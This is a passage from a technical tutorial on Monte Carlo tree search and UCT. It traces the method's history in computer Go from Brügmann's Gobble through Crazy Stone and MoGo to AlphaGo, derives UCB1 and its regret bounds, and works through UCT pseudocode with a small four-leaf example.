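# Monte Carlo Tree Search and UCT: From Bandit Theory to Language Tasks

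## What Monte Carlo tree search does and how it arose

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing an action whose consequences unfold over many later steps. Starting from the current situation, a program simulates possible continuations and records the results in a tree that grows with every trial. It gives more of the later trials to continuations that have turned out well. When time runs out, it takes the first step with the best record. The name comes from Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (May 2006), and the best-known form, UCT, comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (September 2006). Both grew out of older work, some on the board game Go and some on planning in general.

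### States, actions and the simulator

A state is a situation that requires a decision, and an action is one of the available choices. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. A state in Go is a position with one player to move, and the actions are the legal moves. An action leads to a new state and may bring a reward, which is a number. In Go, the reward comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

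Many problems also involve chance, so that the same action can lead to different states. The usual model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define it by:

- a set of states S, which may be infinite
- a set of actions a₁, …, aₖ
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
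- rewards R(s, a), the payment for taking action a in state s.

The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in every state. Its value from state s is the expected sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

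V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. The worth of taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards is then

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The best action in s is the one with the largest Q*(s, a). Where the problem has a fixed last step, as a game does, γ can be 1. A two-player game needs one change: the opponent picks every other action and wants the reward to be low.

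For a large problem, nobody can write down the table of transition probabilities. MCTS needs only a simulator, which Kearns and colleagues call a generative model. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns the reward and one next state, drawn at random according to the transition probabilities. The program can query the simulator about any state any number of times, and can return to an earlier state to try a different action. In Go, the rules of the game serve as the simulator.

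The root of a search tree is the present state, each branch is an action, and the node at the end of the branch is a state that follows. If every state offers b actions (the branching factor), a tree of depth d has b^d end points. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts chess at about 37 possible moves per turn and 57 turns per game, and Go at about 200 moves and 300 turns. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.9 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, with nearly the whole game still to come. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. No computer can search them all, so a program has to judge positions without examining everything that could follow.

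### Two ways to value a position

Chess programs solved this by stopping at a limited depth and scoring the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without playing on. Experts write the formula, or a program tunes it from recorded games. Minimax search then carries the scores up the tree. A node takes the highest score among its children where Black moves and the lowest where White moves.

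Gelly and colleagues draw a small example with three moves (Black, White, Black) and two options at each move. If Black takes the first option, one White reply leads to outcomes of 7 or 3 and the other to −4 or −2. If Black takes the second, one reply leads to 5 or 9 and the other to −6 or −4. Black will choose the better outcome of each pair on the last move, so White's replies are worth 7 and −2 after the first option and 9 and −4 after the second. White will choose the lower value in each case, so Black's options are worth −2 and −4, and Black should take the first.

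The other way to value a position is to play on from it at random until the game ends, do this many times, and average the results. Each continuation is called a rollout. If N(a) rollouts begin with action a and their rewards total W(a), the estimated value of a is W(a)/N(a). This requires no knowledge beyond the rules. Randomness is useful even in a game without chance, because a fixed way of playing produces only one continuation from each position. Gelly and colleagues point out that even if such a player erred in just 10% of states, it would build the same errors into every estimate.

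Averaging has a serious weakness, though, because a plain average measures how a position fares against a careless opponent. In the small example, if all three choices are random, both of Black's options average exactly 1. The average hides the difference that minimax found because a random White often fails to pick the damaging reply.

Minimax needs a good evaluation function, and none was available for Go. The size of the game explains only part of the difficulty. Coulom observes that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet chess techniques did not produce a program that could beat experienced players even there. In chess, counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, call such simple measures "next to worthless" in Go, where the effect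 of a stone may show only 50 or 100 moves later. Chess programs can also stop their search at quiet positions, where no capture is pending, but Go positions are seldom quiet. Programmers tried to compensate with databases of thousands of hand-entered patterns, but decades of that work brought programs only to the level of weak amateurs.

### Random games and sparse trees

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) dropped the evaluation function. Its program, Gobble, gave each side a list of moves in order of preference and played whole games by working down the two lists. It credited the final score to every move played in the game and re-sorted the lists by average score. It also swapped neighbouring moves in the lists at random, with a probability that fell to zero by the end of the run. This is simulated annealing, a technique from physics that helps a search avoid settling too early on a mediocre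 answer. Gobble's only Go knowledge beyond the rules was a ban on filling in its own last safe points, without which the random games would make no sense.

Brügmann estimated that Gobble played at about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board. Lower kyu numbers mean stronger players, and a human who has played a few games is at 30 to 35 kyu. Gobble was therefore weak, but it got some useful information from random games. After 10,000 of them from an empty board, it valued an opening move at the centre at about 5 points and most corner moves at 1 or 2, which agrees with what beginners learn.

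Gobble played too few games to estimate moves precisely, and it kept no search tree. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so if results swing by 100 points, estimating a move's value to within one point takes around 10,000 games. Brügmann's PC needed about a minute to play several hundred. Without a tree, Gobble stored one average for each move, whatever the opponent had played before it, and it repeatedly made threats that work only when the opponent overlooks them.

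Kearns and colleagues studied how large a tree has to be for a near-optimal decision in any MDP. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, first presented in 1999, calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions from the present state. It does the same from every state that comes back, continuing to depth H, and gives the states at the bottom the value zero. It then works upwards through the tree. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is the maximum over its actions.

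The amount of computation is on the order of (kC)^H. This does not depend on the number of states, because C and H depend only on the number of actions, the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the acceptable error. A moderate sample is enough, even though it may represent the possible next states poorly, because the calculation uses only their average value.

Sparse sampling's guarantee is remarkable, but the tree it requires can be far too large to build. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, and a tolerated error of 1 on a scale where values can reach 10, the published formulas give a depth of 79 and a width C of about 5 × 10¹⁰, so the tree has more than 10⁸⁷⁰ end points. These are worst-case figures, and a far smaller tree is often enough. But Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator faces exponential growth on some problems. Their example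 is a tree with two actions at each step and a single reward at one random end point. Finding the reward takes on the order of 2^H calls, because nothing along the way indicates where it is. The proof also applies to every later method in this history, including UCT. In Go, the same move from the same position always has the same result, so the sparse tree is the full tree and sparse sampling saves nothing.

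Sparse sampling also samples terrible actions as heavily as promising ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári calculate that if a program could consider only half of the actions at each of D levels, the work would fall by a factor of 2^D, which is about a thousand at ten levels.

Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002) took the first step in that direction in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes*. They borrowed from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each state, their algorithm uses the results so far to choose which action to sample next. It does this with upper confidence bounds, which are optimistic estimates that come down as evidence accumulates. In the journal version, Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus (2005) proved that the bias of the value estimate shrinks at the rate (ln N)/N, where N is the number of samples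 per state. The worst-case running time is of order (kN)^H for k actions and depth H, so it again grows exponentially with depth but does not depend on the number of states.

The algorithm is recursive. It values each sampled next state by running the whole procedure from that state down to the last level, which returns a single number. It does not store that number or record which actions did well, so if the search reaches the same state again, it starts over. Kocsis and Szepesvári explain that Chang and colleagues had in mind problems where the same state rarely recurs. The recursion is also a problem in timed games, because the first action at the root has no value until the program has finished searching everything beneath it.

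### 2006: Crazy Stone, UCT and MoGo

Coulom's Go program, Crazy Stone, runs one complete game at a time from the root and keeps the early part of each game in memory as a tree. Every node stores how many games have passed through it and how they ended. The program adds a new node when a game continues past a node that an earlier game visited. Each game immediately improves the estimates all the way up to the root, so the program can stop at any time and choose a move.

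Earlier programs that combined random games with a tree had thrown out moves that looked bad, for good. Coulom considered this dangerous, because a move can look bad in random play and turn out to have a winning follow-up once the search goes deeper. Crazy Stone lets the chance of trying a move become small but never zero. It picks move i with a probability proportional to

exp(−2.4 (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2(σ₀² + σᵢ²))) + εᵢ.

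Here μᵢ is the estimated value of move i, σᵢ² is the variance of that estimate, and the index 0 marks the current leader. The first term approximates the probability that move i is actually better than the leader. It equals 1 for the leader and about 0.09 for a move whose estimated value trails the leader's by the square-root term, which measures their combined uncertainty. The small constant εᵢ gives every move some chance of being selected.

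Coulom knew the bandit literature but gave two reasons for not using its methods unchanged. Bandit theory assumes that each slot machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution, whereas the results of a move in a tree change as the search below it improves. Bandit rules are also designed to limit bad choices during learning, but in a Go program the number of bad simulated moves doesn't matter as long as the move it finally plays is good.

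Crazy Stone won an online tournament ahead of eight other programs, but the tournament had only six rounds, and Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor. Better evidence of its strength comes from 100-game matches on the 9×9 board against GNU Go, a free program of the traditional kind. Crazy Stone won 25% of the games with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16, while GNU Go used about 22 seconds a game. Coulom concludes that the program scales well with computing time, which is plausible, but the matches are too short to establish it. He reports margins of 4 to 5 points as 95% confidence intervals, but they are the size of one standard error for 100 games. The true intervals are about twice as wide, so the rise from 25% to 36% could be chance.

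Kocsis and Szepesvári's UCT also runs complete sequences from the root and remembers the results, but it chooses actions at each node with a bandit rule, UCB1. This rule picks the action with the highest sum of its average payout and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. They answered Coulom's first objection by proving that, with a suitably scaled bonus, the chance of a wrong choice at the root still goes to zero even though the payouts drift. UCT improves on the algorithm of Chang and colleagues by remembering results, which helps only when the search keeps returning to the same states. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, and left real games for later.

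The Go program MoGo was already using UCT in July, two months before the UCT paper came out. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007), describe it as the first Go program to use UCT. MoGo took its method of growing the tree from Crazy Stone, its selection rule from UCT, and its evaluation by random games from the line of programs that began with Gobble. It scored each random game as a win or a loss, whereas Crazy Stone had used the margin in points.

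The Go program MoGo climbed from a rating of 1650 in July 2006 to 2200 in November on a server where programs play each other on the 9×9 board (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, 2006). It reached 1920 and first place at the start of August, and 2000 by the end of that month. GNU Go is set at 1800 on this scale. By the rating formula, a program rated 1650 should beat GNU Go about 30% of the time, and one rated 2200 about 91%.

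UCT was responsible for only part of the climb. The July version of MoGo played its rollouts almost purely at random and was still weaker than GNU Go. Wang and Gelly then made the rollouts answer the opponent's last move wherever one of a few simple local patterns matched. With 70,000 iterations per move, this raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. More time per move also helped, and the evidence for this is firmer than Coulom's. With purely random rollouts, MoGo won 26% of 100 games at 5 seconds a move, 42% of 500 games at 20 seconds and 52% of 400 games at 60 seconds.

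A single search tree over the whole position later proved workable on the full 19×19 board, though Coulom had doubted that it was reasonable. Gelly and colleagues report that the strongest traditional programs had been ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By the time of their survey, Zen, a program built on MCTS, was ranked 4 dan there, among the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined MCTS with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, by four games to one.

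## The UCB1 rule for dividing trials among uncertain options

At every node, UCT has to decide which action to try next. It uses UCB1, a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which the player makes one choice at a time and sees the reward immediately, with no tree to search.

### Bandits and regret

A player has K options. Each trial of option i gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a fixed distribution with mean μᵢ. The player does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the option just tried. The player aims to collect as much total reward as possible over n trials. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, suggest clinical trials as a more worthwhile application than slot machines, with several treatments of unknown effect and many patients to treat one after another.

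Write μ* for the highest mean, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ for the gap between option i and the best one, and Nᵢ(n) for the number of the first n trials that go to option i. Regret is the expected loss from not choosing the best option every time:

R(n) = nμ* − E[total reward] = Σ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ(n)].

We can therefore bound the regret by counting how often the player chooses each worse option. Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise give 0. Each trial of the worse option yields 0.1 less on average, so a player who divides n trials equally has a regret of 0.05n.

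Always taking the option with the best average so far can leave the player stuck on the worse option. Suppose the player tries both options once and then follows the averages. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option fails on its first trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then 0 and the other average always stays above 0, so the player never returns to the better option. The expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.02 per trial. Exploring at random on a fixed share of the trials also produces regret that grows in proportion to n, because the player keeps exploring at the same rate even after it is clear which option is better.

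### How slowly regret can grow

Lai and Robbins proved that regret has to grow at least logarithmically. Their result covers every rule that does reasonably well on all problems, in the sense that its regret grows more slowly than any power of n, such as n^0.1. This excludes a rule like "always choose option 1", which has no regret when option 1 happens to be the best. For all other rules, in the long run,

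R(n) / ln n ≥ Σ Δᵢ / KL(i, best),

where the sum runs over the worse options. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For options that pay 1 with probability p or q, and otherwise 0, it is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which option i is slightly better than the current best. A good rule must choose option i almost always in the altered problem. Only trials of option i can distinguish the two problems, and after m of them the chance of being misled is roughly exp(−m · KL). To be wrong only rarely over n trials, a rule must reduce this chance to about 1/n, which takes m = ln n / KL trials of option i.

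In the example, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, so the player must try the worse option about 49 ln n times, for a regret of 4.9 ln n.

Lai and Robbins proved the result for families of distributions with a single unknown parameter. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) give a short proof for any set of distributions that have means. They also note that the result fails if the player knows the best mean in advance, because a suitable rule can then keep the regret below a fixed limit however long it runs.

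### From Hoeffding's inequality to the bonus

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain this minimum in the long run. These rules compare upper confidence bounds, but their bounds are generally hard to compute because they depend on the whole sequence of rewards. UCB1 uses only each option's average reward and number of trials. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) derived UCB1 from an earlier rule by Agrawal and proved a guarantee that holds after any number of trials.

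*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the underlying principle "optimism in face of uncertainty". For each option, the player calculates the highest mean reward that is still plausible given the results so far, then picks the option with the highest value. The player gains if that option is as good as hoped, and otherwise the extra trial lowers its value.

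Hoeffding's inequality makes "plausible" precise. Let X̄ be the average of s independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ. Then for any ε > 0,

P(X̄ ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−2sε²),

and the same bound holds for P(X̄ ≤ μ − ε). With 100 trials, the chance that an average is too high by 0.1 or more is at most e⁻², or 14%. With 1,000 trials it is at most e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion.

The proof starts from a lemma, also due to Hoeffding: for one reward X between 0 and 1 and any λ, the mean of exp(λ(X − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). For s independent rewards these factors multiply. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean, then gives

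P(X̄ ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(sλ²/8 − sλε).

The choice λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest and turns it into exp(−2sε²).

The next step is to run the inequality backwards. Choose a tolerable failure probability δ, set exp(−2sε²) = δ, and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2s)).

Auer and colleagues let the failure probability shrink as the run goes on, taking δ = t⁻⁴ after t trials in all. Since ln(1/δ) is then 4 ln t, the margin becomes √(2 ln t / s). This is the exploration bonus. UCB1 tries every option once and from then on picks the one with the highest score

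X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / sᵢ),

where X̄ᵢ is the option's average reward and sᵢ its number of trials.

Suppose that after 100 trials the player has tried the better option 60 times and the worse one 40 times, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5. The bonuses are 0.39 and 0.48, so the scores are 0.99 and 0.98, and UCB1 picks the better option. At this stage the bonuses are nearly as large as the averages, and the rule divides its trials fairly evenly.

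The logarithm ensures that the player never stops trying any option. While the player neglects an option, its sᵢ stays fixed and ln t keeps growing, so its bonus rises without limit and eventually lifts its score above the others. If the bonus depended on sᵢ alone, the player could permanently abandon an option after unlucky early results. But the logarithm grows so slowly that the player rarely returns to a poor option. If an option's average trails the leader's score by a steady 0.5, its bonus must reach 0.5 before the player tries it again, which happens when t = exp(sᵢ/8). Each further trial of that option therefore requires the total number of trials to grow by another 13%.

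### The regret guarantee

Auer and colleagues proved that after any number n of trials, UCB1's regret is at most

Σ 8 ln n / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ,

where both sums run over the worse options. The proof counts how often UCB1 can choose a worse option i. Whenever it does, i's score is at least as high as the best option's, and at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best option's average is too low by at least its bonus.
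- Option i's average is too high by at least its bonus.
- Option i's bonus is more than half the gap Δᵢ.

If all three were false, the best option's score would be above μ*. Option i's score would be below μᵢ plus twice its bonus, which is at most μᵢ + Δᵢ = μ*. UCB1 would then have chosen the best option.

Option i's bonus, √(2 ln n / s), falls to half the gap Δᵢ once the option has had s = 8 ln n / Δᵢ² trials. After that many trials, UCB1 can choose option i only if an average is misleading.

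Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. The number of trials each option has had by time t depends on the earlier rewards, so the proof allows for every possible pair of counts. There are fewer than t² pairs, and the chance of failure for each is at most 2t⁻⁴, so the total chance at time t is at most 2/t². Summed over all t, this adds at most π²/3, or about 3.3, trials on average, however long the run lasts. The fourth power in t⁻⁴ keeps this sum finite. Option i therefore gets at most 8 ln n / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3 trials on average, and multiplying by Δᵢ gives the theorem.

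*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the same argument works for a family of rules. The argument requires that an option's bonus eventually shrink below its gap, and that its average reward rarely differ from its true mean by more than the bonus.

UCB1 thus achieves the logarithmic growth that Lai and Robbins showed to be the best possible, but with a larger constant. For rewards of 0 or 1, the divergence is at least 2Δᵢ², so their minimum is at most ln n / (2Δᵢ) per option. UCB1's guaranteed bound is at least sixteen times their minimum.

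### Two options, 0.6 and 0.5

With a gap of 0.1, the guarantee comes to 80 ln n + 0.4. At 10,000 trials this is about 737, which is worse than the 500 that equal division loses. At 100,000 trials it is about 921, while equal division loses 5,000. The guarantee becomes better than equal division at around 15,400 trials. Below about 7,100 trials it is uninformative, because choosing the worse option every time would lose less.

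UCB1 itself does much better than its guarantee. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derived a formula for its actual regret from the observation that UCB1 keeps the scores of all options nearly level. An option that gets ahead receives more trials, and its bonus falls. With two options, it is enough to find the n₁ and n₂ that add up to n and satisfy

0.6 + √(2 ln n / n₁) = 0.5 + √(2 ln n / n₂).

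For n = 10,000, the solution gives the worse option 877 trials, whereas the theorem allows up to about 7,370. Han and colleagues' proof assumes normally distributed rewards and a fixed ln n in the bonus, so the figures for this example are estimates. In their simulation with two options and 3,000 trials, the formula closely matched the measured regret.

| Regret after n trials | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
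|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| UCB1, guaranteed maximum | 553 | 737 | 921 |
| UCB1, estimate from Han and colleagues' formula | 25 | 88 | 173 |
| Lai and Robbins's long-run minimum, 4.9 ln n | 34 | 45 | 56 |

Most of the slack in the guarantee comes from allowing for the case where the worse option's average is too high by a full bonus. In that case, the bonus must fall below half the gap before UCB1 is sure to prefer the better option. Usually the average is close to the true value, and UCB1 switches to the better option about when the worse option's bonus falls below the whole gap, which takes a quarter as many trials. The better option also has a bonus, which reduces the number further.

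A guarantee for long runs is therefore of little use for predicting regret in short ones, and so is the Lai–Robbins minimum. At 1,000 trials, UCB1's estimated regret is below that minimum, which applies only as n grows without limit. Garivier and colleagues describe three phases: the player first tries all options about equally and regret grows almost linearly, then differences start to show, and finally growth becomes logarithmic. They note that applications may often not reach the last phase, especially with many options. They also proved that every rule goes through the first phase if it always gives the best option at least an equal share of trials on average. With means of 0.51 and 0.5, every such rule spends at least a quarter of its first 620 or so trials on the worse option.

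The theorem's bound is too pessimistic when gaps are small. The term 8 ln n / Δᵢ grows without limit as the gap shrinks, even though choosing a nearly equal option loses almost no reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi combine these two facts into a bound of order √(nK ln n) that holds for any gaps. Han and colleagues proved that UCB1 does lose this much on the hardest problems, whereas the best possible rules lose only about √(nK).

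In practice, other rules often beat UCB1. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a fixed trial phase followed by a permanent choice did slightly better than an upper-confidence rule, but only when the trial phase had the best possible length. Auer and colleagues found that their variant, UCB1-Tuned, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments. UCB1-Tuned estimates how much each option's rewards vary and gives a smaller bonus to options whose rewards vary less. They could not prove a regret bound for it, and *UCB-min* (2026) still lists it as lacking one.

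### Boltzmann exploration

Boltzmann exploration, a popular alternative, chooses at random but favors options with better average rewards. It picks option i with probability proportional to exp(X̄ᵢ/τ), where X̄ᵢ is the option's average reward. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains that the temperature τ controls the randomness. At zero the player always picks the option with the best average, and at very high temperatures all options are equally likely.

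The formula ignores the number of trials behind each average, so an option that averages 0.5 after two trials has the same chance of being chosen as one that averages 0.5 after two thousand. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows why lowering the temperature over time does not solve this. Even a player who knew both means would have to raise 1/τ about as fast as ln t / Δ, where Δ is the gap between the means, to keep regret logarithmic. But if 1/τ exceeds 2 ln t from the start, regret can grow in proportion to n. In the paper's example, the worse option always pays 0.5 and the better one pays 0 or 1. If the better one pays 0 at first, the player may never return to it. When the gap is below 0.5, 1/τ must eventually exceed 2 ln t, so the player has to raise it slowly at first and faster later. Timing this correctly requires knowing the gap and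 the length of the run.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to each average, with less noise for options that have had more trials. Coulom's formula for Crazy Stone also accounted for the uncertainty of the estimates.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation assumes independent draws, but Auer and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough. Rewards of different options may depend on each other, as long as the expected value of each option's next reward is μᵢ whatever its earlier rewards were. The proof does not hold if the same error affects every trial of an option, because more trials then bring the average closer to the wrong value while the bonus shrinks as it would for a correct one.

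Each option's mean reward must also stay the same over time, but rewards drift inside a search tree. In the extreme case, an opponent sets the rewards. UCB1 involves no randomness (apart from ties), so an opponent who knows the rule can predict each choice. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an opponent who rewards only option 2 whenever the player is about to choose option 1, and only option 1 otherwise. The player earns nothing, while one of the two options gives a reward in at least half of the n trials, so the regret is at least n/2. Only a rule that randomises its choices can avoid this.

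The range of the rewards must be known, because the bonus has to be on the same scale. If rewards run from 0 to b, the bonus must be b times as large as it is for rewards from 0 to 1. A Go program that scored games by their margin in points but kept the bonus for rewards between 0 and 1 would hardly explore, since a lead of a few points would outweigh almost any bonus. Conversely, if all the rewards fall between 0.50 and 0.52, the standard bonus is much larger than the differences between them, and the player divides the trials almost equally.

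Finally, the player needs a finite list of options, short enough to try each one at least once. In a Go position with about 200 legal moves, UCB1 spends its first 200 trials trying each move once, before it uses any averages to choose. If there are too many options to list, it never finishes this first step. The guaranteed bound is also a sum over the worse options, so it grows from 80 ln n for one move that trails the best by 0.1 to nearly 16,000 ln n for 199 such moves.

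## Running UCT step by step

UCT treats every node of the search tree as a separate bandit problem. The options are the actions available in the node's state, and the result of choosing an action is the total reward the simulated sequence collects from that point on. A sequence usually passes through several nodes, so it provides a trial for several of these problems.

### The algorithm

The pseudocode below is for a problem with one decision-maker. All counts and averages start at zero. The constant c scales the exploration bonus, and c = 1 gives the UCB1 bonus.

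```
UCT(s₀):
    create a root node for s₀
    while time remains:
        node ← root;  path ← empty list;  G ← 0

        while node is not terminal:                      (selection)
            if node has an untried action:
                a ← an untried action
            else:
                a ← the action with the largest
                    Q(node, a) + c · √(2 ln N(node) / N(node, a))
            (r, s′) ← simulator(node, a)
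            append (node, a, r) to path
            if the tree has a node for s′ below (node, a):
                node ← that node
            else:
                create a node for s′                     (expansion)
                G ← rollout(s′)                          (evaluation)
                leave the inner loop

        for each (node, a, r) in path, last one first:   (backup)
            G ← r + γ · G
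            N(node) ← N(node) + 1
            N(node, a) ← N(node, a) + 1
            Q(node, a) ← Q(node, a) + (G − Q(node, a)) / N(node, a)

    return the root action with the most visits
```

Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 paper presents the search as one recursive function rather than as a list of phases. The function chooses an action, gets a reward and a next state from the simulator, and calls itself on that state. When the call returns a value, the function multiplies it by γ, adds the reward, uses the sum to update the action's average, and returns the sum to its caller. The recursion ends at a terminal state, which is worth 0, or at a leaf of the tree, where an evaluation supplies the value. An outer loop repeats this until time runs out.

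The division into four phases came later. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Bakkes and colleagues, 2008) presented MCTS as a general framework for games and named the phases selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) uses the same four. The recursive version does the same work, with selection happening as the calls go down the tree and backpropagation as they return.

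During selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score, and an untried action has an infinite score. If an action's outcome is random, the simulator draws the next state, so one action can have several child nodes.

Trying every action once takes even more simulations in a tree than in a single bandit problem, because the rule applies at every node. Most positions in a Go tree never get as many visits as they have legal moves. Crazy Stone therefore picks moves at a node with simple heuristics until the node has had as many visits as the board has points, which is 81 on the 9×9 board.

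Expansion usually adds one node per iteration, for the first state on the path that is not yet in the tree. Wang and Gelly note that this saves memory and time compared with the 2006 version of UCT, which created more nodes in each simulation. Chaslot's doctoral thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), lists alternatives. A program can add all the children of a node after a certain number of visits, or add none before then. The choice generally has little effect on playing strength.

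Two routes can lead to the same state. On a grid, "left, then up" ends on the same square as "up, then left". A strict tree stores that square as two nodes, and the search estimates the value of each separately. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lets both routes share one node if they reach the state after the same number of steps. It keeps separate nodes for different depths because the value of a state can depend on how many steps remain. Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode also keeps its statistics by state and depth.

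To evaluate the new node, the program runs a rollout from it and adds up the discounted rewards. Chaslot reports that one rollout method can beat another in direct play yet produce a weaker program when MCTS uses it. If an evaluation function is available, the program can call it instead of running a rollout.

Backup goes through the path in reverse. Each action's return is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that followed. Suppose three actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The last action then receives a return of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the first 0.81. The update formula keeps a running average, so the program doesn't have to store old returns. If an action has averaged 0.5 over two visits and the next return is 0.9, its new average is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.63.

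### Two players

In a two-player game, the players have opposite goals, so the program has to reverse the result each time it moves up one level. If rewards run from −1 to 1, it replaces G with −G. Browne and colleagues compare this to negamax, a way of writing minimax search in which every node maximises its own player's value. If rewards are 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, the program replaces G with 1 − G. Either way, Q(s, a) measures how good action a is for the player who moves in s, so the selection rule stays the same.

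It is easy to make mistakes when converting a reward from one player's perspective to the other's. Wang and Gelly's pseudocode negates the rollout result once and then takes 1 − value at every further level, which is wrong both for rewards in [−1, 1] and for rewards in [0, 1]. For games with more than two players, Browne and colleagues use a list of rewards with one entry per player, and at each node the search maximises the entry of the player who moves there.

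### A tree with four leaves

The smallest tree that shows how UCT behaves has two levels of choice. The root offers actions A and B. After A, the same decision-maker chooses between leaf A1, which gives a reward of 0.9, and leaf A2, which gives 0.1. After B, both leaves give 0.6. The best plan is A followed by A1.

In this example, every iteration runs to a leaf, so there are no rollouts. Rewards are not discounted. The program tries A before B at the root, and the second leaf before the first. The bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the program has taken the action from that node. The table shows the scores at the start of each iteration, and the visits and averages at the end.

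| Iteration | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Reward | A: visits, average | B: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A, A2 | 0.1 | 1, 0.10 | 0, none |
| 2 | 0.10 | untried | B, B2 | 0.6 | 1, 0.10 | 1, 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.78 | B, B1 | 0.6 | 1, 0.10 | 2, 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.65 | B, B2 | 0.6 | 1, 0.10 | 3, 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.56 | A, A1 | 0.9 | 2, 0.50 | 3, 0.60 |
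| 6 | 1.77 | 1.64 | A, A1 | 0.9 | 3, 0.63 | 3, 0.60 |
| 7 | 1.73 | 1.69 | A, A1 | 0.9 | 4, 0.70 | 3, 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 1.74 | B, B1 | 0.6 | 4, 0.70 | 4, 0.60 |

B leads at first because the program happened to try A's bad leaf before its good one. By iteration 5, A's growing bonus has raised its score to 0.10 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.77, while B's score has fallen to 0.60 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.56. The program goes back to A, tries the other leaf and finds the 0.9.

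From then on, the program can use the payoffs recorded at node A to choose between A1 and A2. At iteration 6, A1 scores 0.9 + 1.18 and A2 scores 0.1 + 1.18, so the program takes A1 again. The payoffs of A, as seen from the root, are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. They change even though nothing in the tree is random, because the program is learning which leaf below A to take. This drift breaks the assumption behind UCB1's guarantee.

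A's average drifts both up and down. Iteration 9 goes to A1 and raises the average to 0.74. By iteration 10, leaf A2's bonus has grown large enough for the program to try it again, and the average drops back to 0.63. These return visits become rarer as the count grows, so the average slowly approaches 0.9. Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence proof has to allow for this drift at every level of the tree.

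If an opponent chose the leaf, the same four numbers would make B the right choice instead of A. The opponent wants the root player's reward to be low, so at node A the leaf A2 is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the opponent and A1 only 0.1. The search below A would concentrate on A2, and the average of A would fall towards 0.1.

### Average or maximum

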